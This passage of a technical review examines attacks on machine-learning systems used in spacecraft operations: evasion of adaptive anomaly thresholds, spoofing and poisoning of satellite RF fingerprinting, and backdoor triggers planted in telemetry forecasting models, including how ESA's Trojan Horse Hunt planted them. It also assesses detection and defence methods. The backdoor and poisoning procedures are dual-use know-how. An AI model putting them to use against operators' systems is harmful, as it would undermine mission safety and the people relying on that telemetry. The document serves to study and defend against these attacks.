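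Links between channels make this attack harder, as they do gradual poisoning. Capelli and colleagues' reaction-wheel detector, for example, reads 16 channels together. To disguise one wheel's speed, an attacker would have to adjust its motor current and temperature to match, and the satellite's measured rotation would still have to agree with the speeds of all four wheels. The NASA detector judges each channel separately, so an attacker could falsify one without matching the others. Hundman and colleagues listed the links between channels as a problem they had yet to address.

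The SMAP and MSL data cannot show how much protection these links provide, because each model has only one telemetry input. The other inputs, 24 for SMAP and 54 for MSL, encode commands as zeros and ones. The attack formula changes all inputs, so it would produce command values that are neither zero nor one, which a simple check would catch. If the published attacks changed the command inputs, the measured losses are partly unrealistic. The KOMPSAT-5 data are more suitable because they have 4 to 35 channels per subsystem, but the formula does not ensure that the altered channels stay physically consistent.

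An attacker might succeed by changing fewer inputs. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) takes a method that picks out the most influential inputs and applies it to sensor and actuator data from the SWaT water plant. The paper cites earlier work in which this method succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the inputs. On a spacecraft, the attacker may not be able to reach the most influential channels.

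Not knowing the model is less of an obstacle, since attacks with substitute models caused much of the same damage. But Tariq and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get the data to train a substitute, either from public sources or by probing the system, which they acknowledge may not be possible in a closed system.

### Limiting how far the threshold can move

An operator can put upper and lower bounds on an adaptive threshold. In the simple example, a lower bound of 1.2 would prevent the false alarm after the quiet stretch, and an upper bound of 1.9 would catch the error of 2.0 after the noisy one. But the upper bound would also cause more false alarms when the noise is not caused by an attacker. If the errors followed a normal distribution, they would exceed 1.9 for about 58 minutes a day, compared with two minutes for the unbounded threshold of 2.4. These figures are rough, because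 Hundman and colleagues found that the errors on their channels were never normally distributed. Nobody seems to have measured how well such bounds work against an attacker.

Extending the history from 35 hours to 30 days would slow the attacker down. An attacker holding the error at 1.55 would need about a week to push the threshold past 2.0. The 20-minute decoy would raise the lowest NASA threshold only to 1.7, but the effect would last a month. The threshold would also adapt more slowly to harmless changes, and processing a long history for every channel takes a lot of computation. No one appears to have measured this defence under attack either.

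Another option is to leave flagged errors out of the history. The survey describes a method called SPOT, which updates its threshold only from points that raised no alarm. This would stop the decoy, but not an attacker who keeps the errors just below the threshold.

Monitoring the noise itself may be more useful. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes a detector, not designed for spacecraft, that becomes less sensitive when data arrive faster. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could flood the detector with data to hide an event, and suggests a separate detector for the data rate. A telemetry system could similarly raise an alarm when the average residual or the threshold rises unusually far. Manoeuvres would also set off this alarm, so it would need to account for the mission schedule.

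### Making the model harder to fool

Adversarial training adds altered examples to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. Tariq and colleagues discuss this defence but did not test it. They cite evidence that training against one type of attack can make a model more vulnerable to others, and a study in which each of 13 recent defences failed against at least one attack adapted to it.

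Liu and colleagues tested a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It makes 1,000 copies of each window, adds random noise to each copy, and uses the median anomaly score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a change to the window with a total size (Euclidean distance) of up to 0.25 cannot push the median above the 69th percentile of the scores before the change or below the 31st. No change of that size can therefore cause a false alarm if the 69th percentile is below the threshold, or hide an anomaly if the 31st is above it. The team then extended the guarantee to cover small shifts in time.

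Under the attack on the MSL data, the defence raised F1 from 0.694 to 0.784, still below the 0.896 without an attack. The F1 it guarantees is much lower, only about 0.5 on the SMAP data against attempts to hide anomalies with a total change of up to 0.2. Changing all 25 inputs by 0.1 over a 50-step window, as in the earlier study, could amount to a total change of about 3.5 if both teams scaled their data the same way. The defence can also make a detector worse when there is no attack. At the default noise level, COUTA's F1 fell from 0.911 to 0.706 on MSL, although it rose from 0.794 to 0.961 on SMAP. The defence also scores 1,000 copies of every window, which may be practical on the ground but would be a heavy load for a satellite's computer.

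An operator could also add a second model that the attacker did not plan for. In a simulated control system, *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) used TimesFM, a general forecasting model, to catch attacks designed to evade conventional detectors. TimesFM also detected replays of old data on all sensors at once. An attacker who could query TimesFM and adapt to it shifted the system's state by only 0.007 on average, a 91-fold reduction. When TimesFM detected an attack, its predictions could replace the corrupted readings, which reduced the error in the estimate of the system's state even when the system's only sensor was compromised.

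## Can a ground receiver be made to trust an attacker's transmitter?

If a ground station accepts any transmission in the right format, an attacker may be able to feed it false telemetry with just a software-defined radio, which does most of its signal processing on a computer and can cost a few hundred dollars. Transmitter fingerprinting is a proposed defence that identifies a radio by small flaws in its hardware. It relies on a trained neural network and stored examples of genuine transmissions, and an attacker can target either.

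### How a receiver recognises a satellite

Dong and Akan (2026), in *Fisher Information Limits of Satellite RF Fingerprint Identifiability for Authentication*, analyse two such flaws. A power amplifier does not amplify strong and weak signals by exactly the same factor. A mixer, which combines the two components of a radio signal, gives them slightly unequal strength or timing. Both distort the waveform slightly without changing the message.

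SatIQ, a system that Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Watch This Space*, built for the Iridium communications satellites, looks for these distortions in the message header. The header contains the same bits every time, so any difference in the waveform comes from the hardware or from the signal's path through the air. A neural network turns the header into a vector, the fingerprint, and the receiver compares it with stored fingerprints from the same transmitter:

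$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The receiver accepts the message if the distance is below a threshold. Each training example contains two messages from one transmitter and one from another, and the network learns to place the matching pair closer together. This lets the network handle a new satellite without retraining, as long as the receiver has a few example messages from that satellite.

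This is attractive for older satellites because it requires no changes to them. Many send data without a cryptographic authentication code, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and their computers are too weak to add one. Others had protection that failed after launch because keys leaked or the method became outdated.

SatIQ is much better at spotting an attacker's radio than at telling satellites apart. Smailes and colleagues measured both with the AUC, the probability that the system ranks a random genuine case above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. SatIQ distinguished Iridium transmitters with an AUC of 0.698 when it compared each message with 16 examples. It distinguished genuine messages from recordings replayed through another radio with an AUC of 0.946, using 32 examples. A threshold that accepted 90% of genuine messages also accepted 15% of the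 replayed ones. Reducing the share of replayed messages accepted to 1% meant rejecting a third of the genuine ones. A later version, described in *SatIQ* (2025), used 10.29 million messages and reached an AUC of 0.960.

The method works better on some constellations than on others. On Orbcomm satellites, *OrbID* (Solenthaler, Smailes and Strohmeier, 2025) got an AUC of 0.98 for detecting replays but only 0.53 for telling satellites apart. Dong and Akan offer a plausible reason. An unbalanced mixer turns a symbol $x$ into $K_1x+K_2x^*$, where $x^*$ is the complex conjugate of $x$. If the signal uses only the symbols 1 and −1, then $x^*=x$ and the output is $(K_1+K_2)x$, which looks just like a change in signal strength. Iridium uses four symbols, so this part of the fingerprint is at least measurable there.

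### Interference that makes genuine messages fail

In *SATversary* (2025), Smailes, Köhler and colleagues attacked SatIQ in three ways. The first is interference that disturbs the fingerprint but leaves the message readable. The attacker knows the network's weights, which are public, and can transmit near the ground station at the right moment.

The team used recorded Iridium messages and a channel emulator, a device that imitates the fading and echoes of a radio path. They optimised one interfering signal to push fingerprints away from their genuine position, then tested it on messages they had not used in the optimisation. They measured the share of genuine messages that SatIQ rejected, with the threshold set to reject 5% when there was no attack.

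The rejection rate reached 50% when the interference had between one ten-thousandth and one-thousandth of the satellite signal's power. Ordinary noise must have about half the signal's power to produce the same rate, and noise that strong also stops the receiver from decoding messages. *Sticky Fingers* (2024) had therefore concluded that fingerprinting did not make denial of service easy. The optimised attack overturns that conclusion, at least for an attacker who knows the model.

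The harm depends on what the receiver does with a rejected message. If it discards the message, a very weak transmitter can cut off the data. If it only warns an operator, the attacker has caused a false alarm.

### Removing the attacker's own fingerprint

A replayed message carries the fingerprint of the attacker's radio on top of the satellite's. In the second attack, the attacker uses a generative adversarial network to try to cancel the fingerprint of their own radio. A generator alters messages before transmission and is trained against a discriminator, which learns to tell the results from genuine messages. The attacker needs recordings of genuine messages and a pair of radios for training, but doesn't need SatIQ's weights.

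The team sent the altered messages from one radio to another by cable, and in most tests the signal also passed through the channel emulator. The table shows SatIQ's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set to accept false messages as often as it rejects genuine ones. A rate of 50% is no better than chance.

| Radio path | Plain replay | Replay altered by the generator |
|---|---|---|
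| Cable only | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Emulated countryside, clear line of sight | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Emulated dense city, no line of sight | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The generator helped a lot in the countryside setting but hardly at all in the city. It worked almost as well with other radios of the same model, so an attacker would not have to train a new generator for each device. A simpler method, which optimised an added signal directly, got fewer than 10% of false messages accepted unless that signal was strong enough to replace the original.

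These results probably make SatIQ look weaker than it is. They compare one message with one example, and SatIQ does badly under that condition even against plain replays. On the replays recorded for the original SatIQ study, using 16 examples instead of one lowered the equal error rate from 18.8% to 7.7%. The published figures do not show how well the generator would do against a receiver that uses 16 examples or averages over many messages.

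### Poisoning the stored examples

Fingerprints shift over time. In the 2023 tests, SatIQ did better on messages from 16 days after its training period when it compared them with fresh examples. Smailes and colleagues therefore recommended replacing the examples from time to time, but warned that storing a spoofed message by mistake would defeat the whole system. The third attack in *SATversary* is meant to cause that mistake.

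Suppose fingerprints have only two dimensions, so each is a direction on a page. The satellite's stored example points to 0° and the attacker's radio produces fingerprints at 90°. The distance between two fingerprints is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The receiver accepts distances below 0.5, which correspond to angles below 60°. The attacker's distance is 1 − cos 90° = 1, so the receiver rejects the message.

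Now suppose the receiver keeps up to date by replacing its example with any accepted message at a distance above 0.1. The attacker sends a crafted message with a fingerprint at 40°. Its distance is 1 − cos 40°, or about 0.23, so the receiver accepts it and stores it as the new example. The receiver now accepts messages from the attacker's radio, which are 50° from the new example, at a distance of 0.36. It also still accepts the satellite's messages, which are 40° away on the other side. The network's weights haven't changed, so each message gets the same vector as before, but the receiver now compares that vector with the crafted message's.

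Smailes and colleagues call this inclusive poisoning, because the receiver accepts both transmitters. It isn't possible with a threshold of 0.2, or about 37°, if the transmitters are at 0° and 90°, because no direction is close enough to both. In exclusive poisoning, the attacker can still get its transmitter accepted by sending crafted messages at 30° and then 60°, but the receiver will then reject the satellite.

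In the experiment, the attacker knew the weights and the stored examples and could get messages into the system by spoofing or a brief break-in. Using recorded messages, the team counted how many crafted messages it took to move the stored example from one Iridium transmitter to another, stopping after 50. Exclusive poisoning took more messages as the threshold became stricter, and failed at the strictest settings. Inclusive poisoning failed below a threshold of about 0.3. The strictest threshold reported for SatIQ in 2023 was 0.665, and even that rejected more than half of genuine messages. If the two studies' distances are comparable, a working receiver's threshold would probably be high enough for inclusive poisoning to succeed.

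But the team never sent the crafted messages through a radio, and it targeted other satellites' fingerprints and a random one, not the fingerprint of an attacker's device. The team acknowledges that cheap radios may not reproduce the messages accurately enough. A laboratory waveform generator could, but the team said in 2023 that a suitable one cost at least $60,000.

The published attack also does not account for genuine messages that arrive in the meantime. In the example, the satellite's next message would be 0.23 from the poisoned example, so the receiver would store it and undo the attack. If the attacker's radio transmitted first, the receiver would store its message at 0.36 instead and lock the satellite out. The attacker would then have lasting access, but the failure of all the satellite's messages would be hard for the operator to overlook.

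### How this differs from poisoning the network

Poisoning the network's training data changes its weights, which may change the fingerprints of every transmitter. The attacker needs access before or during training, and the operator has to retrain the network to repair it. Poisoning a stored example affects one transmitter, can happen while the system is in use, and ends when the operator restores the old example. Auditing the network would not reveal the poisoned example. ESA's log-monitoring platform has a similar weakness in its reference collection.

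The attack comes from research on face recognition, where phones update their stored picture of the owner. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts when they knew the network, and in about 15% when they did not. They also found that the direction of the updates can reveal the attack. Innocent changes in a face tend to go in various directions, while an attacker's updates keep moving towards the attacker's face, as the crafted messages at 30° and 60° move towards 90°. Checking the direction caught over 99% of attacks after two updates, with equal error rates of 7% to 14%. Nobody appears to have tried this check on satellite signals, where ageing hardware might also cause a steady shift in one direction.

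Smailes and colleagues suggest that operators choose when to update the examples, or pick new ones at random from recent messages, so that an attacker cannot trigger a replacement. In 2023 they had suggested checking a message in another way before storing it, such as by measuring the direction it came from. A message from a transmitter on a nearby roof would fail that test even if its fingerprint matched. They have not tested any of these measures against the poisoning attack.

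### The attacker's model as a detector

The discriminator from the spoofing attack was trained to recognise an attacker's radio, so the team also tried it as a defence. It needs genuine messages from only one transmitter, whereas SatIQ learns by comparing many, so an operator with a single satellite could use the discriminator.

The defence's equal error rate was 0.37% against plain replays through the radios used in training, and 0.42% with other radios of the same model. On the replays from the original SatIQ study, which came from a radio model not used in training, the rate was 15.9% with 16 examples, about twice SatIQ's 7.7%. The paper's claim that the defence works on unseen transmitters is therefore well supported only for radios of models used in training. The team recommends training on several types of radio before deployment.

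The error rates may also be very low because only the replayed messages had passed through the emulator. The discriminator could have learned to recognise the emulated radio path as well as the radio.

### Tests over the air

The genuine messages in *SATversary* came from real satellites, but the team broadcast none of its attacks, partly to avoid breaking radio regulations. The evaluation that the abstract describes as "in the real world" used real radios connected by cable.

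Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IriSig-Spoof*, transmitted false Iridium messages over the air, indoors and from 25 and 50 metres away outdoors. They did not try to disguise the radio's fingerprint. A network trained only on genuine signals rejected about 86% of the false messages at a threshold meant to reject 5% of genuine ones. When it was allowed to reject only 1% of genuine messages, it rejected between 52% and 59% of the false ones. The SatIQ team's antenna in Oxford picked up six or seven messages a second. At that rate, rejecting 1% of genuine messages would mean about four false rejections a minute.

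Guo and colleagues also trained detectors on examples of false signals. Detectors trained in one or two indoor settings were nearly perfect there, but in some unfamiliar settings they rated false messages as more genuine than real ones. The attacking radio was the same throughout, so the detectors had probably learned the echoes and obstructions of particular rooms. Adding a third setting to the training largely solved the problem. Because the study used only one attacking radio, we can't tell from it how well the detectors would work against another.

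### When cryptography would remove the problem

If a satellite attaches a cryptographic code to each message and the receiver rejects any message without a valid one, an attacker who lacks the key cannot forge telemetry, even with a disguised fingerprint or a poisoned example. The weak interference would also lose most of its effect, because the receiver would no longer need the fingerprint and could accept any message it can decode that has a valid code.

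An authentication code alone does not expose a replay, because a copied message still carries a valid code. A protected time stamp or counter lets the receiver reject old copies. Delay is harder to counter in satellite navigation because the receiver calculates its position from arrival times. Holding back an authentic signal by a fraction of a second can make that position wrong. Cryptography does not protect against interference strong enough to drown out the message, or against an attacker who has stolen the key or taken over the satellite. Dong and Akan add that managing keys across hundreds of satellites is still difficult.

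Fingerprinting is at most a secondary defence for a new satellite that can check and renew its keys, where it is mainly useful against replays and delays. Operators of old satellites that cannot do this have to rely on fingerprints and other checks, such as comparing what several ground stations received, which would force an attacker to deceive every station at once.

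## Can a hidden trigger be planted in a telemetry model, and can it be found?

ESA ran a public competition, the Trojan Horse Hunt, from 29 May to 29 August 2025 to find out whether an inspector could recover a backdoor's trigger, the pattern that activates it, from a model of spacecraft telemetry. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid triggers in models trained on real telemetry and how well 217 teams reconstructed them. Earlier competitions of this kind had covered image classifiers, language models and several other types of model, but not time series.

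The models in the competition forecast telemetry and do not detect anomalies, and the organisers did not test how a false forecast would affect an alarm. But many detectors compare a forecast with the measurement that follows, so the effect on such a detector can be worked out in theory.

### How the organisers planted the triggers

The organisers used three channels from 14 years of real telemetry in ESA's anomaly detection benchmark. They averaged the readings over 10-minute intervals, which left about 736,000 time steps. The forecasting model, N-HiTS, is a neural network with separate parts for slower and faster changes. ESA's operations centre uses it to develop telemetry forecasts and may deploy it. It takes the latest 400 values of each channel, a little under three days of data, and forecasts the next 400.

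The organisers first trained a clean model on the whole dataset. They then fine-tuned it 45 times, training it a little further on a small amount of data, to produce 44 models with one trigger each and a control model with none. A trigger is a set of values added to the normal readings. Each trigger lasts 75 samples, or 12.5 hours, and affects one, two or all three channels. Most have simple shapes, such as a sine wave, a square wave or a single pulse.

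To fine-tune the model, the organisers split the last tenth of the dataset into three equal segments. They left the first segment clean to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and added the trigger to the other two every 400 time steps. They fine-tuned the model on the first two segments and used the third to check that the backdoor worked. The poisoned training data therefore made up 1/30 of the dataset, or between five and six months of telemetry.

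The spacing probably explains why the method works. If copies of the trigger start 400 steps apart and one of them lies in the 400 steps that the model reads, the next lies at the same place in the 400 steps it has to forecast. The model learns that one copy follows another. Kotowski and colleagues describe the result with two equations, in which $f_c$ is the clean model, $f_p$ the poisoned one, $X$ the recent telemetry and $T$ the trigger:

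$$f_p(X)\approx f_c(X)$$

$$f_p(X+T)\approx f_c(X)+T$$

The clean and poisoned models give nearly the same forecast for telemetry without the trigger. When the trigger is present, the poisoned model adds a copy of it to the forecast. For example, if the clean forecast for some moment is 0.40 and the trigger's value at the matching point is 0.05, the poisoned model forecasts about 0.45.

The poisoned thirtieth of the dataset made up half of the data used for fine-tuning. As with gradual poisoning, an operator who updates a model only on recent telemetry gives an attacker a similar advantage. The organisers did not report how well the attack works if the attacker controls, say, a tenth of the fine-tuning data. They also discarded some triggers because the model reacted too weakly or not at all, so the 44 backdoors show that a trigger can be planted in this model, but not how often an attacker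 would succeed.

### Why ordinary checks miss the backdoor

An operator would normally accept an updated model if it forecasts held-back telemetry about as accurately as the old one. A poisoned model passes this test because of the first equation. The organisers stopped the fine-tuning once the model reacted to the trigger as intended, so that its other behaviour would change as little as possible.

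The test could even favour the poisoned model. If the operator took the test data from the same poisoned period as the training data, only the poisoned model would correctly forecast the repeated triggers.

Looking through the training data may not reveal the trigger either. Kotowski and colleagues say it is usually hard to find by eye, with simple statistics or with anomaly detection. The inspector may not even have the data, for example because a subcontractor trained the model or because it was trained on board.

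Even a pattern that activates the model may be harmless. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* gives the example of a new sequence of telecommands, whose effect on the telemetry the model should learn. The organisers therefore asked for the shape of each trigger, not just a yes or no, so that an engineer could judge whether it looks like a manoeuvre or tampering.

### What a false forecast could do to an alarm

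What follows is an inference from the two equations, since nobody has tested it on a spacecraft detector. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the residual is too large. Let $y$ be the measurement and $e$ the clean model's ordinary error. If the trigger has recently appeared and the telemetry has since returned to normal, the poisoned model's residual is

$$y-f_p(X+T)\approx y-f_c(X)-T=e-T$$

With an ordinary error of up to 0.01, a threshold of 0.03 and a trigger value of 0.05, the residual is between 0.04 and 0.06, so the detector raises an alarm even though the readings are normal. The alarm would come nearly three days after the trigger, and engineers who examined the telemetry from the time of the alarm would find nothing wrong with it.

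The poisoned model can also miss a real disturbance. If the pattern recurs when the model forecasts it, the measurement also contains $T$, and the residual shrinks back to $e$. The clean model would have given a residual of about 0.05 and raised an alarm. An attacker could use this to make a repeated disturbance look expected.

However, if a backdoor copies its trigger into the forecast, a detector sensitive enough to flag the false forecast would normally flag the trigger first. The trigger is as large as the false forecast, and nothing in the earlier telemetry allows the model to predict it. The attacker would have to accept that first alarm or choose a trigger that engineers already expect, such as the telemetry pattern of a routine manoeuvre. A faint trigger that caused a large change in the forecast would avoid this problem.

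Kotowski and colleagues describe a more serious scenario, in which an attacker who knows the telemetry pattern of some event could train the model to predict that the event will soon happen again. In the worst case, the spacecraft could enter safe mode repeatedly. In a milder case, mission controllers would receive many false forecasts.

They do not explain how the forecast would lead to safe mode. One possibility is that software puts the spacecraft into safe mode whenever the model forecasts a failure. If the telemetry from safe mode contained the trigger, the model would forecast another failure a few days later, and the cycle would continue. But if the forecast goes only to an operator, as most alarms do today, the operator can break the cycle by checking the actual readings.

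### How to search for an unknown trigger

The organisers started from Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers. It searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier choose a particular label. Making a normal classifier label pictures of many different things "cat" takes large changes. If the same small patch makes the classifier label all of them "cat", it may be the trigger of a backdoor.

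A forecasting model has no labels, only an endless range of possible forecasts, so the searcher has to make some assumption about the response. The organisers told the teams that the response copies the trigger. Their own baseline method looks for a candidate trigger $\delta$ that minimises

$$L(\delta)=-1.5\,D(\delta)+2\,K(\delta)-0.5\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

Here $D$ is how much the forecast changes when the candidate is added to the input, and $K$ is the difference between the forecast and the altered input. The first term favors candidates that change the forecast a lot, and the second favors those whose forecast follows the shape of the altered input. The last term favors large candidates, unlike Neural Cleanse, which favors small ones. Without this term, the search might return an empty trigger.

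The second term has a weakness. Even without a trigger, the next three days of telemetry never look exactly like the last three, so $K$ also includes ordinary changes in the signal. The winner, Ambros Marzetta, who competed as AmbrosM, compared the change in the forecast with the candidate instead:

$$L(\delta)=-\frac{\lVert f_p(X+\delta)-f_p(X)\rVert}{\lVert f_p(X+\delta)-(f_p(X)+\delta)\rVert^{1.3}+0.0001}$$

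The numerator is the size of the candidate's effect on the forecast, and the denominator depends on how far that effect is from an exact copy. Suppose two candidates both change the forecast by 0.05, but one misses an exact copy by 0.01 and the other by 0.04. Their scores are about −19 and −3.3. Lower scores are better, so the first ranks far ahead. An empty candidate has no effect and scores zero, the worst possible value.

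Marzetta's method has four main stages:

1. **Global search.** The program tries 35 starting shapes, including lines, steps, oscillations and square waves, in different combinations of channels. It adds each at five places in the input and keeps the one with the best average score.
2. **Local search.** It makes 16 types of small change to that candidate, such as stretching, shifting, tilting or smoothing it, and keeps the improvements.
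3. **Gradient descent.** It adjusts the individual values of the candidate in the direction that improves the score, using many different places in the clean telemetry so that the result does not depend on one stretch of data.
4. **Fixed-point iteration.** It adds the candidate to the input, measures how the forecast changes, and uses that change as the new candidate.

The last stage relies on the copying behaviour. Define the change in the forecast as

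$$G(\delta)=f_p(X+\delta)-f_p(X)$$

For the true trigger, $G(T)\approx T$, so replacing the trigger with the model's response leaves it almost unchanged. If the model's response to a nearby candidate is closer to the true trigger than the candidate was, repeating the replacement moves the candidate closer still. For example, if the true value at one point is 0.05, the candidate has 0.04 and each round halves the error, the values go to 0.045, 0.0475 and 0.04875. If each round doubled the error, they would go to 0.03 and 0.01 and keep moving away from 0.05. An empty trigger also stays the same, because adding it changes nothing, so this stage needs a good starting point from the earlier stages.

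Finally, the program sets a channel to zero if all its values are below 0.005. Kotowski and colleagues found that removing unaffected channels was a key step, and all the top entries with published methods did it. The two best entries also became much more accurate by testing candidates at several places in the input.

### What the scores show

The organisers measured the average error in each reconstruction as a share of the trigger's range:

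$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{225}\sum_{i=1}^{225}\min\left(\frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{R},\,1\right)$$

The 225 values are the 75 samples in each of the three channels, $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ is the reconstructed value, and $R$ is the range of the true trigger, extended to include zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and the worst possible score is 1. The organisers used 15 of the 45 models for a public ranking during the competition and the other 30 for the final result.

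| Method | Average error | Time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing that there is no trigger | 0.173 | none |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Notebook shared by Michael Higgins | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| Second place, ESA Sports | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Winner, AmbrosM | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

Guessing that there is no trigger gives a low error because most triggers leave at least one channel untouched. For example, when the trigger is a sine wave in one of the three channels, this guess has an error of only about 0.11. The baseline's error of 0.150 is therefore poor, just 13% lower than that of the no-trigger guess. The winner's error is 74% lower than the guess's, and its reconstructions look very similar to the real triggers.

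Few teams got that far. Half beat the empty guess and 34% beat the baseline, largely because many reused the notebook Higgins had published. Only 14 teams improved on that notebook.

The hardest trigger to reconstruct was a square wave in two channels, and the winner's reconstruction was the best, with an error of 0.043. Another trigger was a wavelet, a short burst of oscillation that fades at both ends. The poisoned model responded almost equally well to versions shifted slightly in time, so the search could recover the wavelet's shape without finding its exact position. An error in position lowers a competition score but would hardly matter to an operator who wants to know whether a model is safe to use.

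The winner also wrote the program on the assumption that a person had designed the triggers and had therefore chosen simple, conspicuous shapes. That was a good guess for the competition, but an attacker might choose less obvious shapes. The organisers included one irregular, rapidly changing trigger, and Marzetta reconstructed it well, so the method does not depend entirely on the shapes it starts from. ESA Sports had trouble with the same trigger, mainly because its program smooths out rapid changes after the search.

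The control model, which had been fine-tuned on clean data, is a weaker test than it may appear. The correct answer was an empty trigger, so a team could get a perfect score on the control by submitting zeros for everything. 170 teams had a perfect score. The winner's program stopped searching and gave the correct answer, while ESA Sports set the answer to zero by hand after its search repeatedly failed to settle.

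One clean control model is too few to estimate a false positive rate. A method that falsely reported triggers in half of all clean models would still have an even chance of passing. This rate matters a great deal because an operator who inspects every update would presumably see mostly clean models. The competition is good evidence that a search can describe a trigger known to exist, but much weaker evidence that it can tell a poisoned model from a clean one.

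The 13-hour run covered 45 models, so each took about 17 minutes on the two graphics processors that Kaggle, the competition website, provides. That would probably not be a problem for a single inspection, but the search would grow quickly in less convenient conditions.

### What the competition made easier

Kotowski and colleagues call the competition an initial step because it simulated only one type of attack. The teams knew that every trigger was 75 samples long, and each poisoned model had only one. They also knew that the response would copy the trigger, but not how long the delay between them would be.

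A real inspector would not know any of this. Repeating the winner's search for 20 possible lengths and 20 possible delays would take nearly five days per model. More channels also increase the number of possible combinations, from seven with three channels to more than a million with 20. Gradient descent does not have to try every combination, but the winner's global search depends on getting close to the right one first.

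The teams also had the clean model from which the organisers had made the poisoned ones. An operator updating its own model would also have the old version, but could not be sure it was clean. Having the clean model may have mattered less than the teams' other advantages, because the formulas of the two best entries use only the poisoned model's forecasts.

The organisers expected some teams to compare the weights of the clean and poisoned models, which might reveal a backdoor without having to guess its trigger. None of the seven top entries with published methods did this. It is unclear whether other teams tried it and failed or no team tried it.

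Kotowski and colleagues suggest that future competitions use several triggers per model, variable delays, and more complicated links between trigger and response. They also suggest two stronger attacks, BackTime and BadTime.

### Backdoors that do not copy their trigger

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several related time series. The attacker poisons the training data by choosing a moment, overwriting the readings just before it with a trigger, and replacing the readings that follow with the last normal value plus a chosen pattern. The model learns to forecast that pattern after the trigger, and the two can have completely different shapes.

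A second neural network generates the trigger to fit the surrounding readings, so the trigger varies from place to place and has no single shape to reconstruct. The search methods from ESA's competition would probably fail against this backdoor. The change in the forecast is close to $P$ instead of $T$, so fixed-point iteration would replace a correct trigger with the wrong pattern. The winner's score would also penalise the true trigger because the forecast doesn't copy it.

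BackTime's published attacks cover forecasts of only 12 steps. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the range to 720 steps, more than the 400 that ESA's model forecasts. They tested six types of forecasting model on electricity, weather and exchange-rate data, but did not test N-HiTS or use spacecraft telemetry.

BadTime spreads its trigger over the channels that most influence the channel whose forecast the attacker wants to falsify. If one channel tends to affect another ten steps later, the attack places the first channel's part of the trigger ten steps before the false forecast should begin. On a spacecraft, a slight ripple in a temperature could falsify the forecast of a battery voltage. An engineer who noticed the strange voltage forecast might then examine the wrong channel.

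In the main tests, the attack changed 14 readings in each of two channels. Xiang and colleagues measured the average absolute error between the models' 96-step forecasts and the attacker's pattern. It was about 0.72 for models without a backdoor, 0.67 with BackTime and 0.29 with BadTime. The average error on normal data rose by less than 1%.

The team also tested whether two anomaly detectors, USAD and GDN, could detect BadTime's trigger. At a false positive rate of 5%, their recall for inputs with the trigger averaged no more than 8% on any dataset, hardly better than chance. Recall was usually much higher when the team shifted the same readings by three standard deviations instead. BadTime's trigger is harder to detect because it starts as a piece of real data, and the attack penalises sudden jumps and values outside the normal range.

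This kind of trigger would remove the drawback of ESA's copying backdoors. If the trigger is too faint to raise an alarm but produces a large forecast error, the attacker can cause a false alarm without an earlier warning. Hiding an intrusion is probably harder, because the attacker would have to choose a pattern that matches the intrusion's effect on telemetry and get the timing right. Almost any large error is enough to cause a false alarm.

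BadTime assumes an attacker who runs the platform where the victim trains the model and can change both the training procedure and the data. For an operator, the nearest equivalent is a dishonest or compromised supplier. Someone who can only add data to an archive could not carry out the whole attack.

Newer attacks remove other clues that a search might use. The attack in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) lets the attacker choose where in the forecast the false pattern appears, so the pattern need not immediately follow the trigger. *Mind the Intention* (2026) applies backdoors to forecasts that help run electricity distribution networks, where decisions based on a false forecast can do harm.

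### Defences published since the competition

Little defence work has appeared since the competition paper came out in March 2026. The main exception is *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, May 2026), which adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting models and found that most barely helped. It cites ESA's competition, but its main tests use data on road traffic, weather and electrical transformers.

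One of the 13 reconstructs triggers, as Neural Cleanse does. On the traffic data, it increased the forecasts' average distance from BackTime's pattern only from 14.2 to 14.4. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because the attack changes only some of the channels, so a search spread across all of them produces a smeared trigger. This fits the competition, where removing unaffected channels was so important. The problem would presumably be worse with hundreds of channels than with three. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the competition winner's method.

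Checking inputs while the model is in use did not work much better. The best of three methods had an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Defences that watch for unusual errors during training failed because the models learned within a few rounds to fit the poisoned examples as easily as the normal ones.

The team's own defence, TimeGuard, tries to train a clean model on poisoned data. For each channel separately, it selects which windows of data to treat as clean, so it can discard a poisoned channel and still learn from the others.

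In the first, a separate model tries to reconstruct the past from the future. BackTime's poison teaches that a trigger leads to a pattern, but not that the pattern leads back to the trigger, so poisoned windows tend to be hard to reconstruct in reverse. The second test looks for windows that are suspiciously alike, because a backdoor works best if the model sees many similar examples of it. For each window $x_i$, TimeGuard finds the $K$ most similar windows and calculates

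$$S(x_i)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\left(1-r(x_i,x_j)\right)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two windows, with extra weight on the readings near the point where the forecast begins. A low score means that the window has many near-copies. TimeGuard first trains on windows that pass both tests, then gradually adds others that the model forecasts well and that still have few near-copies.

On the traffic data, TimeGuard raised the average distance from BackTime's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3, while the best earlier defence reached 22.4. The error on normal data increased by 2.5%. The results were much weaker on one set of transformer data, where the distance rose from 0.81 to 1.44, about the same as with the earlier defence, and the error on normal data grew by 14%. The paper's claim that this error stays within 5% therefore holds for the traffic data but not for all three datasets.

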